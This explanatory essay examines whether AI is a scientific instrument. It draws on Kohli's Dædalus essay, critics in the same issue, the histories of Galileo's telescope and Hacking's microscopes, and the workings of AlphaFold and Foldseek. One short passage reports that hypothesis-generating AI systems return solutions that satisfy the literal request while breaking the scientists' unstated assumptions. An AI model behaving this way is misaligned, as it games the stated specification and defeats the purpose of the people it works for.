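# Is AI a Scientific Instrument, Like the Telescope or the Microscope?

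## The claim that AI is a scientific instrument

Some scientists and AI companies describe artificial intelligence (AI) as a scientific instrument, the newest in a line that includes the telescope and the microscope. Kohli (2026) states this most explicitly in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, an essay for *Dædalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts & Sciences. Kohli writes that the telescope revealed the extent of the cosmos and the microscope revealed the hidden structure of living things. Kohli calls AI "the latest instrument in this lineage", a telescope for the "data-universe", meaning the mass of scientific measurements that is too large for any person to read. The instrument view is the claim that AI in science is an instrument, like a telescope, and not an agent.

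Pushmeet Kohli founded and leads the AI for Science unit at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Google Research's staff profile *Pushmeet Kohli* lists among the unit's systems AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and AI Co-Scientist, which proposes research hypotheses. The essay therefore describes systems that its author's own employer builds. James Manyika, who edited that issue of *Dædalus*, is also a Google executive, and acknowledges in *Introductory Notes* (2026) that he is "not a bystander". These affiliations are relevant to weighing the claim, but they don't make it wrong.

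### How a learned model finds a pattern

Most of the systems in Kohli's essay come from machine learning, in which researchers fit the parameters of a mathematical function to examples, called training data, instead of writing its rules by hand. The resulting function, called a learned model, turns an input, such as a protein's sequence of amino acids, into an output, such as the protein's three-dimensional structure.

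A toy case shows the procedure. Suppose a forester fells four pines, measures the trunks and counts the rings. The trunks are 10, 20, 30 and 40 centimetres across, and the trees are 20, 41, 59 and 80 years old. The forester suspects that age is some number *w* times width, but doesn't know *w*. A computer can start from any value, for instance *w* = 1, which makes the four trees 10, 20, 30 and 40 years old. That is far too young. The program adds up the squares of the four errors:

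E(*w*) = (10*w* − 20)² + (20*w* − 41)² + (30*w* − 59)² + (40*w* − 80)²

It then calculates whether a slightly larger *w* would raise or lower this total, and moves *w* a step in the direction that lowers it. With a suitable step size, *w* goes from 1 to about 1.6, then 1.84, then 1.93, and settles just below 2. The total error drops from 2,982 to about 2.

The pattern here, captured by the fitted number, is that these pines are roughly two years old for every centimetre of width. Detecting it means finding a function that also gives about the right answer for trees outside the sample. The forester can estimate, without cutting it down, that a fifth pine 25 centimetres across is about 50 years old. Nobody typed in the rule, but people picked the trees, took the measurements, decided that width was worth measuring and chose what would count as an error.

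Scientific models work on the same principle with far more parameters, often many millions. Their functions are usually neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic steps. Manyika describes these networks as universal function approximators, meaning that with enough parameters they can imitate almost any relation between inputs and outputs. Producing the training data can take a great deal of work. AlphaFold learned from about 150,000 protein structures that biologists had worked out over three or four decades, according to its co-creator Demis Hassabis in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026).

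Kohli's best example for comparing AI to a telescope or microscope is probably a brain map from 2024. Jeff Lichtman of Harvard and Viren Jain of Google Research used AI to reconstruct the circuitry in a piece of human brain half the size of a grain of rice, working from more than a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of electron microscope data. The reconstruction contained tens of thousands of cells and over 150 million synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, and some of the structures were new to science. The AI did tracing that no team of people could have done by hand, but the researchers decided what to study.

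### Three claims inside the instrument view

Cases like the brain map make the instrument view look like a single obvious idea. It actually combines a claim about what AI does, a claim about what AI is, and a claim about what follows for its role in science. Set out as an argument:

1. Premise: AI systems in science find patterns in data that are too large for people to search.
2. Premise: a system that does this in scientists' hands is an instrument, and not an agent.
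3. Conclusion: people keep the questions, the judgement and the responsibility.

In a weak sense, an agent is any system that chooses actions towards a goal and adjusts them according to the results. In a strong sense, it is a being that has its own goals, can give reasons and can be held responsible. A program could easily be an agent in the weak sense only. Kohli calls AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics, "a specialized agent", so the essay can be read as a consistent statement of the instrument view only if the agency it denies is the strong kind.

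The argument also depends almost entirely on its premise about what AI is. Finding patterns does not make something an instrument, since a graduate student finds patterns too. Kohli's conclusion needs a further, unstated assumption that whoever uses an instrument continues to exercise the judgement its use requires.

Each claim can be false even if the others are true. For example, the claim about finding patterns in data doesn't describe what AlphaProof does, but a mathematician could still regard AlphaProof as a tool. AlphaProof combines a language model (a model fitted to large amounts of text) with a search procedure that tries possible proof steps. Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics, checks the result. Every proof that passes is used to train the model further, so it gets better at harder problems. The model has certainly learned patterns, but the proof it produces is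 not a pattern in measurements.

The conclusion can fail even if AI is a mere instrument with no goals of its own, because people may stop exercising judgement over it. Kohli sees this danger. The essay cites E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops*, in which people live in the care of a vast machine whose workings they have forgotten, and warns that scientists who depend on systems they do not fully understand may accept the answers with too little scrutiny.

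### Kohli's two positions

Kohli insists that current AI systems "remain a tool in the hands of scientists", a powerful one "but a tool nonetheless". Later in the essay, Kohli describes a move towards AI that "doesn't just facilitate science but begins to do science".

Kohli's wording gives some support to reconciling these statements by date, with AI as a tool now and something more later, since his remark about tools concerns "the current generation" of systems. But the main example of AI that begins to do science, AI Co-Scientist, already existed when the essay appeared. Google launched it in 2025. It is a group of cooperating programs that reads the existing literature and generates hypotheses and experimental protocols in pursuit of goals that people set. Kohli thinks of it as "a symphony of synthetic scientists", a description that would not fit a telescope.

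The tension is sharpest over who asks the questions. Kohli expects scientists to go from solving puzzles to being "architects of questions", which fits the conclusion of the argument above. But the essay also suggests, based on tests of AI Co-Scientist in biomedicine, that AI will help shape the research agenda by raising important questions before anyone has thought to ask them. Both could be true if people choose among the questions that machines propose, though that is a much smaller role than being the architects of those questions.

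Kohli also reports that scientists who work with hypothesis-generating systems find that they must specify a problem extremely precisely, because the systems otherwise tend to return solutions that violate assumptions the scientists never wrote down. An ordinary instrument can be out of focus or badly calibrated. It does not search for solutions, however, so it cannot return one that meets the stated request but defeats its purpose.

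The telescope comparison itself doesn't fully fit. Kohli's telescope can both scan the data-universe and "focus on what matters within that universe", but with a real telescope, the astronomer decides what matters and points the tube at it. If the software makes part of that decision, it takes over some of the judgement that the instrument view reserves for people. This matters little in the pine example, where the forester decided in advance to predict age, but much more when a system ranks hypotheses for a laboratory that can test only a few of them.

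In an interview published the same winter (Shinde, 2026, *AI delivering real-world scientific outcomes*), Kohli hardly sounds like someone describing an instrument. The scale there runs from common intelligence through expert-level to "superhuman intelligence", with protein folding as the example of the last. The most defensible version of Kohli's position is probably that the instrument view fits systems that map one kind of input to one kind of output, and fits less well the more a system chooses what to investigate.

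### Others who share the view

Kohli credits Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, with a vision of AI as "the ultimate lens for deciphering the nature of reality". Hassabis ran the laboratory until August 2026, then became its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, as Axios reported in *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). In the conversation with Manyika, Hassabis says people should think of AI as a tool for "the next decade or so", with human experts supplying the conjectures and hypotheses. After that, he says, AI systems may become "more like collaborators".

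Hassabis's reason is that AI can solve hard problems but cannot yet come up with a deep conjecture, such as the Riemann hypothesis about the distribution of prime numbers. He considers this much harder than solving a problem somebody else has set. By that standard, an AI that proved the Riemann hypothesis would still not match what Bernhard Riemann did in 1859 by posing it.

OpenAI has described AI as both an instrument and a collaborator. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, announced the company's science programme in September 2025 with the goal of building "the next great scientific instrument" (Weil, 2025). The following January, OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) quoted him on AI's growing use as a collaborator. The difference matters for who answers for a mistake, but in company announcements both words probably serve mostly to convey that the product is important.

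In *AI as an Epistemic Technology*, the philosopher Ramón Alvarado (2022) makes the related but more careful claim that AI is primarily an epistemic technology, one designed "to enhance our capacities as knowers". Being useful in research is not enough to qualify. If it were, Alvarado points out, the laboratory coffee maker would have a central role in inquiry, since it keeps the researchers going. The journal version gives three grounds for singling out AI, none of which applies to a hammer, even in a laboratory: its developers design it for inquiry, it works on material such as data, and it does so through operations such as prediction and analysis.

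Alvarado's account is good support for classing AI with the things people build to know more, but it leaves open whether AI is also an agent. In a note, Alvarado allows that such artefacts "may be epistemic agents in their own right", because they carry out epistemic tasks for people. So one can call AI an "epistemic technology" and still reject the view that it is an instrument.

### Objections from the same issue of Dædalus

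Two other essays in the issue disagree with Kohli, for quite different reasons. In *Philosophy of Autonomous Science* (2026), the physicist Mario Krenn and the philosopher Heather Champion grant that AI is at present a useful tool, but think science should move past this stage to artificial scientists that conduct research by themselves. They argue that researchers must first turn traits such as curiosity and surprise into quantities that a computer can maximise.

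Programmers have already built game-playing systems with a crude form of curiosity. These systems earn a reward for actions whose consequences they predict badly, which pushes them towards the unfamiliar. They learned to play many computer games without using the games' own scores. In a scientific system of this kind, people would still write the reward, but the system's prediction errors would determine what it investigated next.

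Even so, Krenn and Champion keep a good part of the instrument view's conclusion. In their future, people remain the "strategic leaders" of science, who set the grand directions and allocate the resources. But they question whether people can validate a discovery that they cannot understand. So people can give up the claim that AI is an instrument without giving up human control of research. Somebody would then have to argue for that control and arrange it, because it would no longer follow from calling AI an instrument.

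The sociologist Alondra Nelson objects to the word "instrument" for another reason. In *Field Theory* (2026), she writes that social scientists study technologies "not as mere instruments but as human products", which direct money and attention and carry their makers' assumptions about what is valuable. Manyika sums up this position by calling AI a "social artifact" as well as an instrument. Nelson adds that AI systems spread well beyond their first use. A credit score, for example, affects a person's chances of getting housing or a job as well as a loan.

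Ownership of the models affects research most directly. Nelson argues that when companies control the strongest models, academics become "users rather than architects of their own methods". These companies don't have to disclose the training data, and they can update a model without warning, withdraw access or raise the price. Nelson sees a strong case for social scientists to refuse proprietary models entirely. AI-assisted surveys can also distort findings by misrepresenting people who leave few digital traces. A study may then appear to describe a whole population while omitting the people a policy affects most.

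Nelson accepts that AI is an instrument, calling it "an array of novel research instruments, sometimes productive and sometimes misleading" in the same essay, but rejects the idea that instruments are free of values. A defender of Kohli could reply that telescopes are also human products, with owners, budgets and committees that allot observing time. That reply is fair but incomplete. The instrument view divides the work of science between the scientist and the device, and Nelson points to a third party, the company that decides what the model is trained on and when it changes. Some of the judgement that Kohli wants scientists to keep may have been the company's from the start.

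## What counts as a scientific instrument

A scientific instrument is a device or procedure that scientists use to detect, measure or reveal something they could not otherwise access. Philosophers of science have written mostly about physical instruments. *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* (Duede, 2022) also counts statistical techniques, computer simulations and randomised controlled trials as instruments. This broader definition is fairer to Kohli, because the narrower one would exclude AI software simply for not being a physical object.

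### Extending the senses

Humphreys (2004), in *Extending Ourselves*, compares instruments, which have widened people's access to the physical world, with computational methods, which have widened their ability to model it mathematically. Humphreys distinguishes three kinds of extension:

- *Extrapolation* stretches an ability that people already have. An astronomer at a telescope sees things too faint or too distant for the naked eye, but is still seeing.
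- *Conversion* takes something that one sense can detect and presents it to another. A spectrogram, for example, turns birdsong into a picture.
- *Augmentation* gives people access to something that none of their senses can detect, such as a magnetic field.

Alvarado (2020) explains in *Computer Simulations as Scientific Instruments* that augmentation usually works through conversion. People can't sense magnetism, but they can watch a compass needle move.

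Computers clearly extrapolate, because they do arithmetic that people can do, only much faster. They also convert, for instance when they display a table of numbers as a coloured map. Humphreys doubted that they had yet augmented anyone's mathematical abilities, but Georgescu, in *Science Needs Scientists*, thinks they have. In the 1960s Bryan Birch and Peter Swinnerton-Dyer used a Cambridge computer to explore equations called elliptic curves, and the results led them to a famous conjecture. More recently, mathematicians using machine learning found unexpected oscillating patterns in related data with hundreds of dimensions. Nobody can picture hundreds of dimensions, so AI does seem to have augmented their abilities.

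Georgescu proposes a fourth kind of extension for AI, integration, in which a system combines large amounts of very different information. An AI system might infer the likely composition of an exoplanet's atmosphere from its spectrum, compare that with existing records and run simulations to fill in the rest. Astronomers may then struggle to trace the path from evidence to conclusion. Georgescu warns that, beyond helping them to see, integration "may increasingly determine what they conclude".

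### Knowledge inside a device

These categories describe what instruments do for people, but don't explain why anybody should believe the results. The philosopher Davis Baird partly answers this by arguing that instruments carry knowledge of their own, separate from the theories that scientists write down. The maker of a mercury thermometer has to know how mercury expands, how to make a narrow tube of even width and where to put the marks. The user doesn't need to know any of this, because the maker has built that knowledge into the thermometer.

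Alvarado reports that Baird sorts instruments into three kinds. Some are models, such as the double helix that James Watson and Francis Crick built to represent DNA. Scientists could use the model to explain and predict, and X-ray evidence could have refuted it, even though it was made of parts rather than sentences. Other instruments create a phenomenon, as an electromagnet does when it pulls iron filings into lines. Measuring instruments combine the two. A thermometer, for example, produces a steady physical effect and has a scale that represents what the effect means.

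A learned model fits Baird's account fairly well. The forester's number in the pine example, two years per centimetre, carries knowledge about trees that the next user can apply without felling any. But unlike a thermometer, whose makers knew what knowledge they were building in, a large neural network gets its knowledge from the fitting procedure, and often no one can state what that knowledge is.

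### Physical and theoretical instruments

Duede divides instruments by the process that produces their output. A physically mediated instrument relies on a causal process in the world. The Geiger counter, which detects ionising radiation, is a tube of inert gas with a high voltage across it, and it works like this:

1. A particle from a radioactive source flies through the tube and knocks an electron off a gas atom.
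2. The voltage accelerates the electron, which hits other atoms and frees more electrons.
3. Those electrons free still more, in a cascade called a Townsend avalanche.
4. The cascade produces a pulse of charge large enough for the circuit to register, and the counter clicks.

As long as the voltage is high enough, the particle causes the pulse whether or not anybody understands why. People can therefore rely on a physically mediated instrument before they have a theory of how it works. Scientists used mercury thermometers for a long time because they had observed that mercury's expansion correlated with temperature. Alchemists tested for acids with litmus centuries before chemists had the concept of pH.

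A theoretically mediated instrument carries out a procedure that people have worked out from known principles. A computer simulation is the standard example. Suppose a cup of coffee at 80 °C stands in a room at 20 °C, and cools each minute at a rate of one tenth of the gap between the two temperatures:

d*T*/d*t* = −0.1(*T* − 20)

A program can calculate the coffee's temperature in steps of one minute. The gap starts at 60 degrees, so the coffee loses 6 degrees in the first minute and drops to 74 °C. The gap is now 54 degrees, so the coffee loses 5.4 degrees in the next minute. After three minutes the program gives 63.7 °C, while the exact solution is 64.4 °C. The program's result is slightly too low because it holds the rate of cooling constant within each minute, while the real rate falls continuously. Steps of half a minute give 64.1 °C, which roughly halves the error.

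This equation can be solved exactly, but the equations for a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) can't, so physicists approximate the answer in small steps. They can still trust the approximation if they have good reason to believe the equations, have coded them correctly and know how the error depends on the step size. In principle, they could do the whole calculation by hand.

Duede acknowledges that many instruments combine physical and theoretical processes, but the distinction is still useful because it separates two reasons for believing a result. A Geiger counter's user needs evidence that radiation reliably causes the reading, while someone using a simulation needs to know which principles the procedure follows and when they apply.

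### How people came to believe the telescope

Galileo's telescope shows that people can come to trust an instrument before anyone has a good theory of how it works. Galileo found four moons of Jupiter in January 1610 and announced them that March in *Sidereus Nuncius* (*The Starry Messenger*). As Wootton recounts in *Galileo's telescopes*, he then invited philosophers and mathematicians in five Italian cities to look for themselves. Some refused, including Cesare Cremonini, a good friend of Galileo's and the highest-paid academic in Italy. Others looked and could not see what he described. Johannes Kepler supported him but did not yet have a decent telescope.

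Martin Horky, a mathematician who attended a demonstration in Bologna, and Antonio Magini, the astronomer he assisted, held that the supposed moons were an optical illusion, according to *Martin Horky*, a page from IMSS, Florence's museum of the history of science. Many witnesses agreed that the telescope worked "wonderfully" on earthly objects but thought it "deceived" in the heavens, according to *Skilled seeing* in First Things.

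This worry was reasonable at the time. People could check the telescope's view of a church tower by walking to the tower, but they had no such check for Jupiter. Mètode's *Galileo and the Telescope* points out that scholars also treated optics as a standard example of how the senses go wrong. Galileo published no theory of the instrument, only some simple reasoning that had led him to put one convex and one concave lens at the ends of a lead tube. Some historians now argue from the telescopes he built that he understood more optics than he disclosed, but the optics of the day could not properly account for refraction, the bending of light on which every lens depends.

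Other people settled the matter by seeing the same things through other telescopes. In April 1611 the Jesuit mathematicians in Rome, whose opinion carried great weight, formally confirmed Galileo's main observations. Ledvoňová notes that they did so more than a year after Galileo's book appeared, and suggests that the order's strict rules on unity delayed them more than doubts about the telescope did. According to Physics World's *The Galileo affair*, Thomas Harriot in England saw mountains on the Moon and Christoph Scheiner in Germany saw sunspots, both independently of Galileo.

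Galileo may have slowed this process. Biagioli argues in *Replication or Monopoly?* that Galileo expected others to confirm his observations easily, and that he tried to hold back potential competitors because he feared they would make the next discoveries and take the credit. If Biagioli is right, some of the delay came from a shortage of good telescopes rather than distrust of them.

Astronomers could accept the telescope's observations and still disagree about what they were seeing. *Galileo and the Telescope*, from the Edward Worth Library, reports that Christoph Clavius, the senior Jesuit astronomer in Rome, long resisted the idea of an uneven Moon, even while his colleagues were celebrating Galileo. Clavius thought it more likely that the Moon was smooth but denser in some parts than in others.

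### Hacking's argument about microscopes

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argues for constructive empiricism, the position that accepting a scientific theory means believing only its claims about things people can observe with their unaided senses. Jupiter's moons count as observable because an astronaut could in principle fly there and look at them, but blood platelets do not, because nobody can shrink to the size of a cell. On this view, a biologist can use a microscope every day without having to believe that its images depict real things.

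The history of the microscope gives this caution some support. Early lenses blurred points and separated colours, and in 1800 the anatomist Xavier Bichat banned microscopes from his laboratory. As late as the 1860s, scientists were debating whether globules that their microscopes had produced were part of living tissue.

Hacking, in *Microscopes*, a chapter of a 1983 book, explains how biologists now tell such artefacts from real structures. The main example is a set of small dots, called dense bodies, that an electron microscope reveals in blood platelets. The argument can be set out in steps:

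1. An electron microscope shows the dots in a particular arrangement.
2. A fluorescence microscope, which detects light that a stained specimen gives off, shows the same arrangement in the same place.
3. The two microscopes depend on physical processes that have almost nothing in common.
4. If the dots were artefacts, it would be a "preposterous coincidence" for two unrelated processes to keep producing the same ones.
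5. The dots are therefore very probably in the platelets.

Hacking's mentor, Richard Skaer, had expected to prove that the dots were artefacts, but he changed his mind within five minutes of examining the finished images. He still had no idea what the dots were, but the argument that they were not artefacts didn't depend on knowing that.

To compare the same part of a cell in both microscopes, the biologists mounted their specimens on a tiny metal grid with lettered squares. The grid provides Hacking's direct answer to van Fraassen:

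1. People draw a large grid in pen and ink, letter its squares, shrink it photographically and deposit metal on the result.
2. Under almost any kind of microscope, the metal disc shows the grid and letters that they drew.
3. They know what the disc should look like because they made it that way.
4. The microscope therefore shows the disc's structure as it is.

Hacking adds that anyone who still doubts the grid must imagine a dozen unrelated physical processes conspiring to mislead.

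In a 1985 reply, van Fraassen objected that this argument is circular. Hacking's evidence that the shrinking preserves the grid comes partly from looking at the result through microscopes, whose reliability is the point in dispute. Van Fraassen also suggested that two microscopes may agree because people have adjusted one to match the other. The circularity is probably less serious than it sounds, since people could shrink a grid in stages and check the first few by eye. The point about adjustment is a useful warning for other cases, but it doesn't apply to Skaer, who was hoping for a mismatch.

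Van Fraassen (2001), in *Constructive Empiricism Now*, later put the doubt differently. He proposes thinking of microscopes as engines that create new things to look at, much as sun and rain create a rainbow, rather than as windows onto an invisible world, as people usually do. Everyone can see and photograph a rainbow, but there is no arch in the sky. Some images do depict real things, such as a tree's reflection in a pond, and a person can look at both the tree and the reflection to study how they line up. With a microscope, a person can only assume that the image lines up with an object in the same way.

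Feser (2026) replies that a microscope image differs from a reflection in important ways, and starts from the experience of looking at a bookshelf through a martini glass. The books were still visible through the gin, though very obscurely. The reply in Hacking's chapter is probably stronger. Biologists can push a fine glass needle into one part of a cell, inject a fluid and watch it come out where they aimed, which nobody can do to a rainbow.

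Van Fraassen can still decline to believe in the cell without contradicting himself, which is all he set out to show. But Hacking's tests matter more for judging instruments than his disagreement with van Fraassen does, because a constructive empiricist also needs a way to tell a good microscope from a bad one.

### Four marks of an instrument

These cases suggest four marks of a reliable instrument. It has causal contact with what scientists are studying, it reliably gives the same output for the same input, its users know the limits within which it works, and people interpret its output. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, finds similar assumptions in the classical theory of measurement. The theory assumes that the relation between the world and the reading is fixed, that people can find errors by calibration (comparing the device's outputs with known values), and that humans are responsible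 for interpretation.

| | Causal contact | Stable relation | Known limits | Someone else interprets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | Direct | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Regression | Through its data | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Simulation | Only through starting values | Yes | Mostly | Yes |
| Star catalogue | Only when its makers observed the stars | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Learned model | Through its data | While its parameters stay fixed | Seldom | In part |

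One test for causal contact is whether the output would change if the thing itself changed. If someone puts a lid on a cup of coffee, a thermometer in the cup will show the coffee cooling more slowly. A simulation of the cooling will keep giving the old temperatures until someone changes the equation.

A regression, which fits a line or curve to measurements, falls in between. The pine formula is a regression that responds to the width of a trunk but to nothing else about the tree. If a shaded pine took 80 years to grow 25 centimetres wide, the formula will still estimate its age as 50. But the forester can see where the formula might fail, because it has a single number with a plain meaning and was fitted to four trees, all between 10 and 40 centimetres across.

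A star catalogue does as well as a thermometer on three of the marks, yet hardly anyone would call it an instrument. The better reason for excluding it is that it stores what astronomers have already found, while a simulation can give them a result that nobody had before. The catalogue's lack of contact with the sky can't be the whole reason, because a simulation would also miss a star exploding tonight that a telescope would show. The marks are therefore best taken as reasons for relying on an instrument, and the definition is still needed to determine what counts as one.

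Some philosophers would exclude simulations as well. Rom Harré reserves the word "instrument" for equipment that registers an effect of the world, such as a thermometer, and calls a working model of part of the world an "apparatus". Alvarado argues that simulations are hybrids that fit neither category neatly, but still counts them as instruments.

Whether a learned model has causal contact with an object depends on the model's input. Hacking compares a digitally reconstructed image of a cell with an accurate picture of the same cell painted on a screen. The viewer sees the cell only in the reconstruction, because a chain of physical events connects the cell to that image. The brain map that Lichtman and Jain produced is like the reconstruction, because an electron beam scanned slices of the tissue before the AI traced the cells. A model's prediction of the shape of something nobody has imaged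 is closer to the painting, even if the prediction is accurate.

An AI system gives the same output for the same input as long as nobody changes its parameters and the program adds no randomness. Retraining can change the output, and Žliobaitė points out that two systems trained differently may measure the same quantity in systematically different ways.

Known limits are the mark of an instrument that learned models most clearly lack. Scientists can seldom tell in advance where a model will fail, and this is one reason Duede denies that they can trust it on the same grounds as either kind of instrument. Astronomers in 1610 had a similar problem with the telescope, which worked on Earth but might give false images of the sky, and they dealt with it by comparing telescopes. Agreement between learned models is weaker evidence if the models share training data, because they may then make the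 same mistakes. Hacking's argument requires unrelated processes, so the most convincing check on a learned model is usually a physical measurement.

AI only partly has the last mark, interpretation by someone else. Scientists still decide what to make of a model's output, but Žliobaitė argues that the model has already done some of the work they used to do, such as separating signal from noise and selecting which features of the data matter. Žliobaitė does not think this makes the model an agent in the strong sense, but it does change what scientists can dispute. Clavius could dispute the mountains on the Moon because he and Galileo saw the same patches of light and dark through the telescope. If it had shown them only the label "mountain", he would have had much less evidence to argue from.

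## Protein structures: predicting them and searching among them

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold is the strongest case for the instrument view. It does one job, predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, and biologists choose the protein and decide what to do with the result. Kohli calls it a "new scientific lens" that has made the structural biology of life "visible at atomic resolution". AlphaFold is very accurate, but whether it makes anything visible depends on where its predictions come from.

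### From sequence to shape

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein can do. Biologists can easily read a protein's amino acid sequence from DNA, but finding its shape by experiment can take months or years. They have to produce enough of the protein, purify it and often crystallize it, and any of these steps can fail. When Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) introduced AlphaFold 2 in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, experimenters had determined the structures of about 100,000 different proteins, out of billions of known sequences.

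Physics determines a protein's shape, but simulating the forces between all the atoms takes too much computing even for moderate-sized proteins. AlphaFold 2 relies heavily on evolution instead. It searches databases of billions of sequences for relatives of the protein, many from other species, and lines up their sequences so that each column holds the amino acids found at one position. Biologists call the result a multiple sequence alignment.

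The alignment contains clues to the shape because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution, even if they are far apart in the chain, as *Starting at Go* (2023) explains. Suppose position 12 has a positive charge and position 47 a negative one in most species, and their attraction helps hold the protein together. If a mutation makes position 12 negative, the two repel each other and the protein may stop working. A second mutation that makes position 47 positive restores the attraction.

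Suppose position 12 is negative in 20% of the species and position 47 is positive in 20%. If the two positions changed independently, both changes would occur in about 4% of species (0.2 × 0.2). If both occur in 19%, the positions may well touch. This is only a hint, because closely related species can also share both changes through common descent.

AlphaFold's designers did not program in a formula for these correlations. During training they hid or altered some entries in the alignment and made the network fill them in, which encouraged it to learn which positions depend on each other. The network then gets from the alignment to a shape as follows:

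1. It keeps one table for the alignment and another with an entry for every pair of positions in the protein. A series of 48 blocks of calculation updates each table using the other.
2. It pushes the pairs towards distances that could all exist in a single shape. If A is 5 ångströms from B, and B is 6 from C, then A can't be more than 11 from C. (An ångström, Å, is a ten-billionth of a metre.) The network therefore updates each pair using the other two sides of such triangles.
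3. It treats each amino acid as a loose piece. All the pieces start at the same point, and the network moves and turns them until they form a folded chain.
4. It feeds the result back in and repeats the calculation, refining the shape each time.
5. It gives coordinates for every atom except the hydrogens, and a confidence score for each residue, as biologists call an amino acid in a chain.

AlphaFold's confidence score, pLDDT, predicts how well the distances around a residue would match the real ones. If the real structure is known, a program can measure the match by comparing the distances from the residue to its neighbours in the predicted and real structures. Each distance gets a quarter of a point for every threshold its error falls below: 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. If a residue has four neighbours, with errors of 0.3, 0.8, 1.5 and 5 Å, the distances get 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0 points, an average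 of about 0.56, or 56 on a scale of 100. The real distances in a new protein are unknown, so AlphaFold estimates the score from what it learned on proteins of known structure. Biologists treat scores above 90 as very high confidence.

AlphaFold 2's designers first trained it on experimental structures, then had this early version predict the structures of about 350,000 more sequences. They kept the confident predictions and trained the network again from scratch, with three-quarters of the examples drawn from those predictions. This considerably improved accuracy. The final network therefore relies on experiments partly indirectly, through the early version's predictions.

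### A blind test

Accurate predictions are little evidence that a program works if its developers already knew the structures. Structural biologists have therefore run a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) every two years since 1994. The organisers collect structures that experimenters have recently determined but not yet released, and give the teams only the protein sequences. Assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures without knowing which team made each prediction.

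AlphaFold 2 entered CASP14, which ran from May to July 2020 and drew 146 entries. The assessors' basic method is to lay a predicted backbone over the experimental one and measure the distances between matching atoms. Each error below is the root mean square of these distances, leaving out the worst-fitting 5%. Across 87 protein domains (parts of a protein that can fold independently), AlphaFold's median error was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best method's was 2.8 Å. When the comparison included all atoms, not just the backbone, the errors were 1.5 Å and 3.5 Å.

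Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), who were on the contest's assessment team, write in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* that AlphaFold's models were often "essentially indistinguishable" from experimental structures. AlphaFold was also accurate outside the contest. Jumper and colleagues tested it on 3,144 protein chains that were newer than the training data and had no close match in it, and found a median error of 1.46 Å.

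CASP is a much better check than astronomers had for Galileo's telescope, but it has a similar gap, because it can only include proteins whose structures experimenters have determined. *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* (2025) notes that proteins that fold stably and behave well in experiments tend to be those AlphaFold 2 predicts with high confidence. CASP therefore provides strong evidence about predictions for such proteins, but weaker evidence about predictions for proteins that nobody has been able to crystallise.

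### Hundreds of millions of structures

Google DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) publish AlphaFold's predictions in a free database. It opened in 2021 with about 365,000 structures and grew to 214 million the next year. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* now puts the total at over 260 million. *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 4.5 million people had used the website by late 2025.

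*The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3*, a 2026 review, reports that AlphaFold raised the share of residues in human proteins with some structural information from 48% to 76%, and cut the number of human proteins with none from 5,027 to 29. But only 36% of the residues in AlphaFold's human predictions have a confidence score above 90.

Most entries show one protein alone, although many proteins work in groups. In 2026 the database's makers predicted almost 31 million complexes of two or more proteins, but judged only 1.8 million reliable enough to publish in full, as The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* reports. Other collections are larger, such as the atlas of 1.1 billion structures that Biohub (2026), a research organisation, predicted with its own model and released in May 2026.

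A database like this resembles a star catalogue more than a telescope, and it can go out of date. Tsitsa, Conev and colleagues (2025) found in *The Aging of the AlphaFold Database* that 631 of the database's 20,504 full-length human structures conflicted with current protein sequences because biologists had revised those sequences since 2021. The 2025 update made the database match the current sequences again.

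### Searching by shape

With so many structures available, biologists can search for proteins shaped like the one they're studying. This is useful because a protein's shape usually evolves more slowly than its sequence. Two proteins with similar shapes may share an ancestor, and perhaps a function, even if their sequences no longer look alike.

Comparing shapes directly is slow because a program has to find the best way to lay one structure over another, and moving one part to fit better changes the fit everywhere else. A popular tool called TM-align would take about a month on one processor core to compare a single protein with 100 million others. Comparing all 100 million with each other would take 10,000 years on a cluster of 1,000 cores.

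Foldseek, which van Kempen, Kim and colleagues (2023) describe in *Fast and accurate protein structure search with Foldseek*, avoids most of this work by turning each shape into text:

1. For each residue, it finds the residue that is closest in space, which may be far away along the chain.
2. It describes how the two neighbouring stretches of chain are arranged, using ten numbers that are mostly angles.
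3. A neural network assigns this arrangement to one of 20 types, each with its own letter. A protein of 300 residues becomes a string of 300 letters.
4. Foldseek searches the strings as other programs search sequences. It first discards proteins that share no similar short runs of letters with the query, then aligns the rest more carefully.

Turning shapes into letters loses some information, but little that matters for the search. Van Kempen and colleagues compared Foldseek with three other tools, Dali, TM-align and CE, on 11,211 structures that experts had already sorted into families. They measured each tool's sensitivity, the fraction of a protein's true relatives that it ranked above its first false match. Foldseek's sensitivity was 86% of Dali's, 88% of TM-align's and 133% of CE's. They also searched the first release of the AlphaFold database for proteins shaped like the enzyme that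 copies the COVID-19 virus's genome. Dali took 10 days, TM-align 33 hours and Foldseek 6 seconds. Foldseek's ten best matches were all known relatives of the enzyme.

Foldseek may best fit Kohli's idea of a "telescope" for the data-universe. It finds similar protein structures in a collection too large for any person to look through, and the biologist points it by choosing the query.

In *Clustering predicted structures at the scale of the known protein universe*, Barrio-Hernandez, Yeo and colleagues (2023) used the method to group the whole database. They first grouped the 214 million proteins by sequence, which left 52 million representatives. Grouping those by shape took about five days on 64 cores. After they removed fragments and structures that matched nothing else, 2.30 million clusters remained. About 31% of these were "dark", meaning they matched no known structure or annotated protein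 family and so had no known function.

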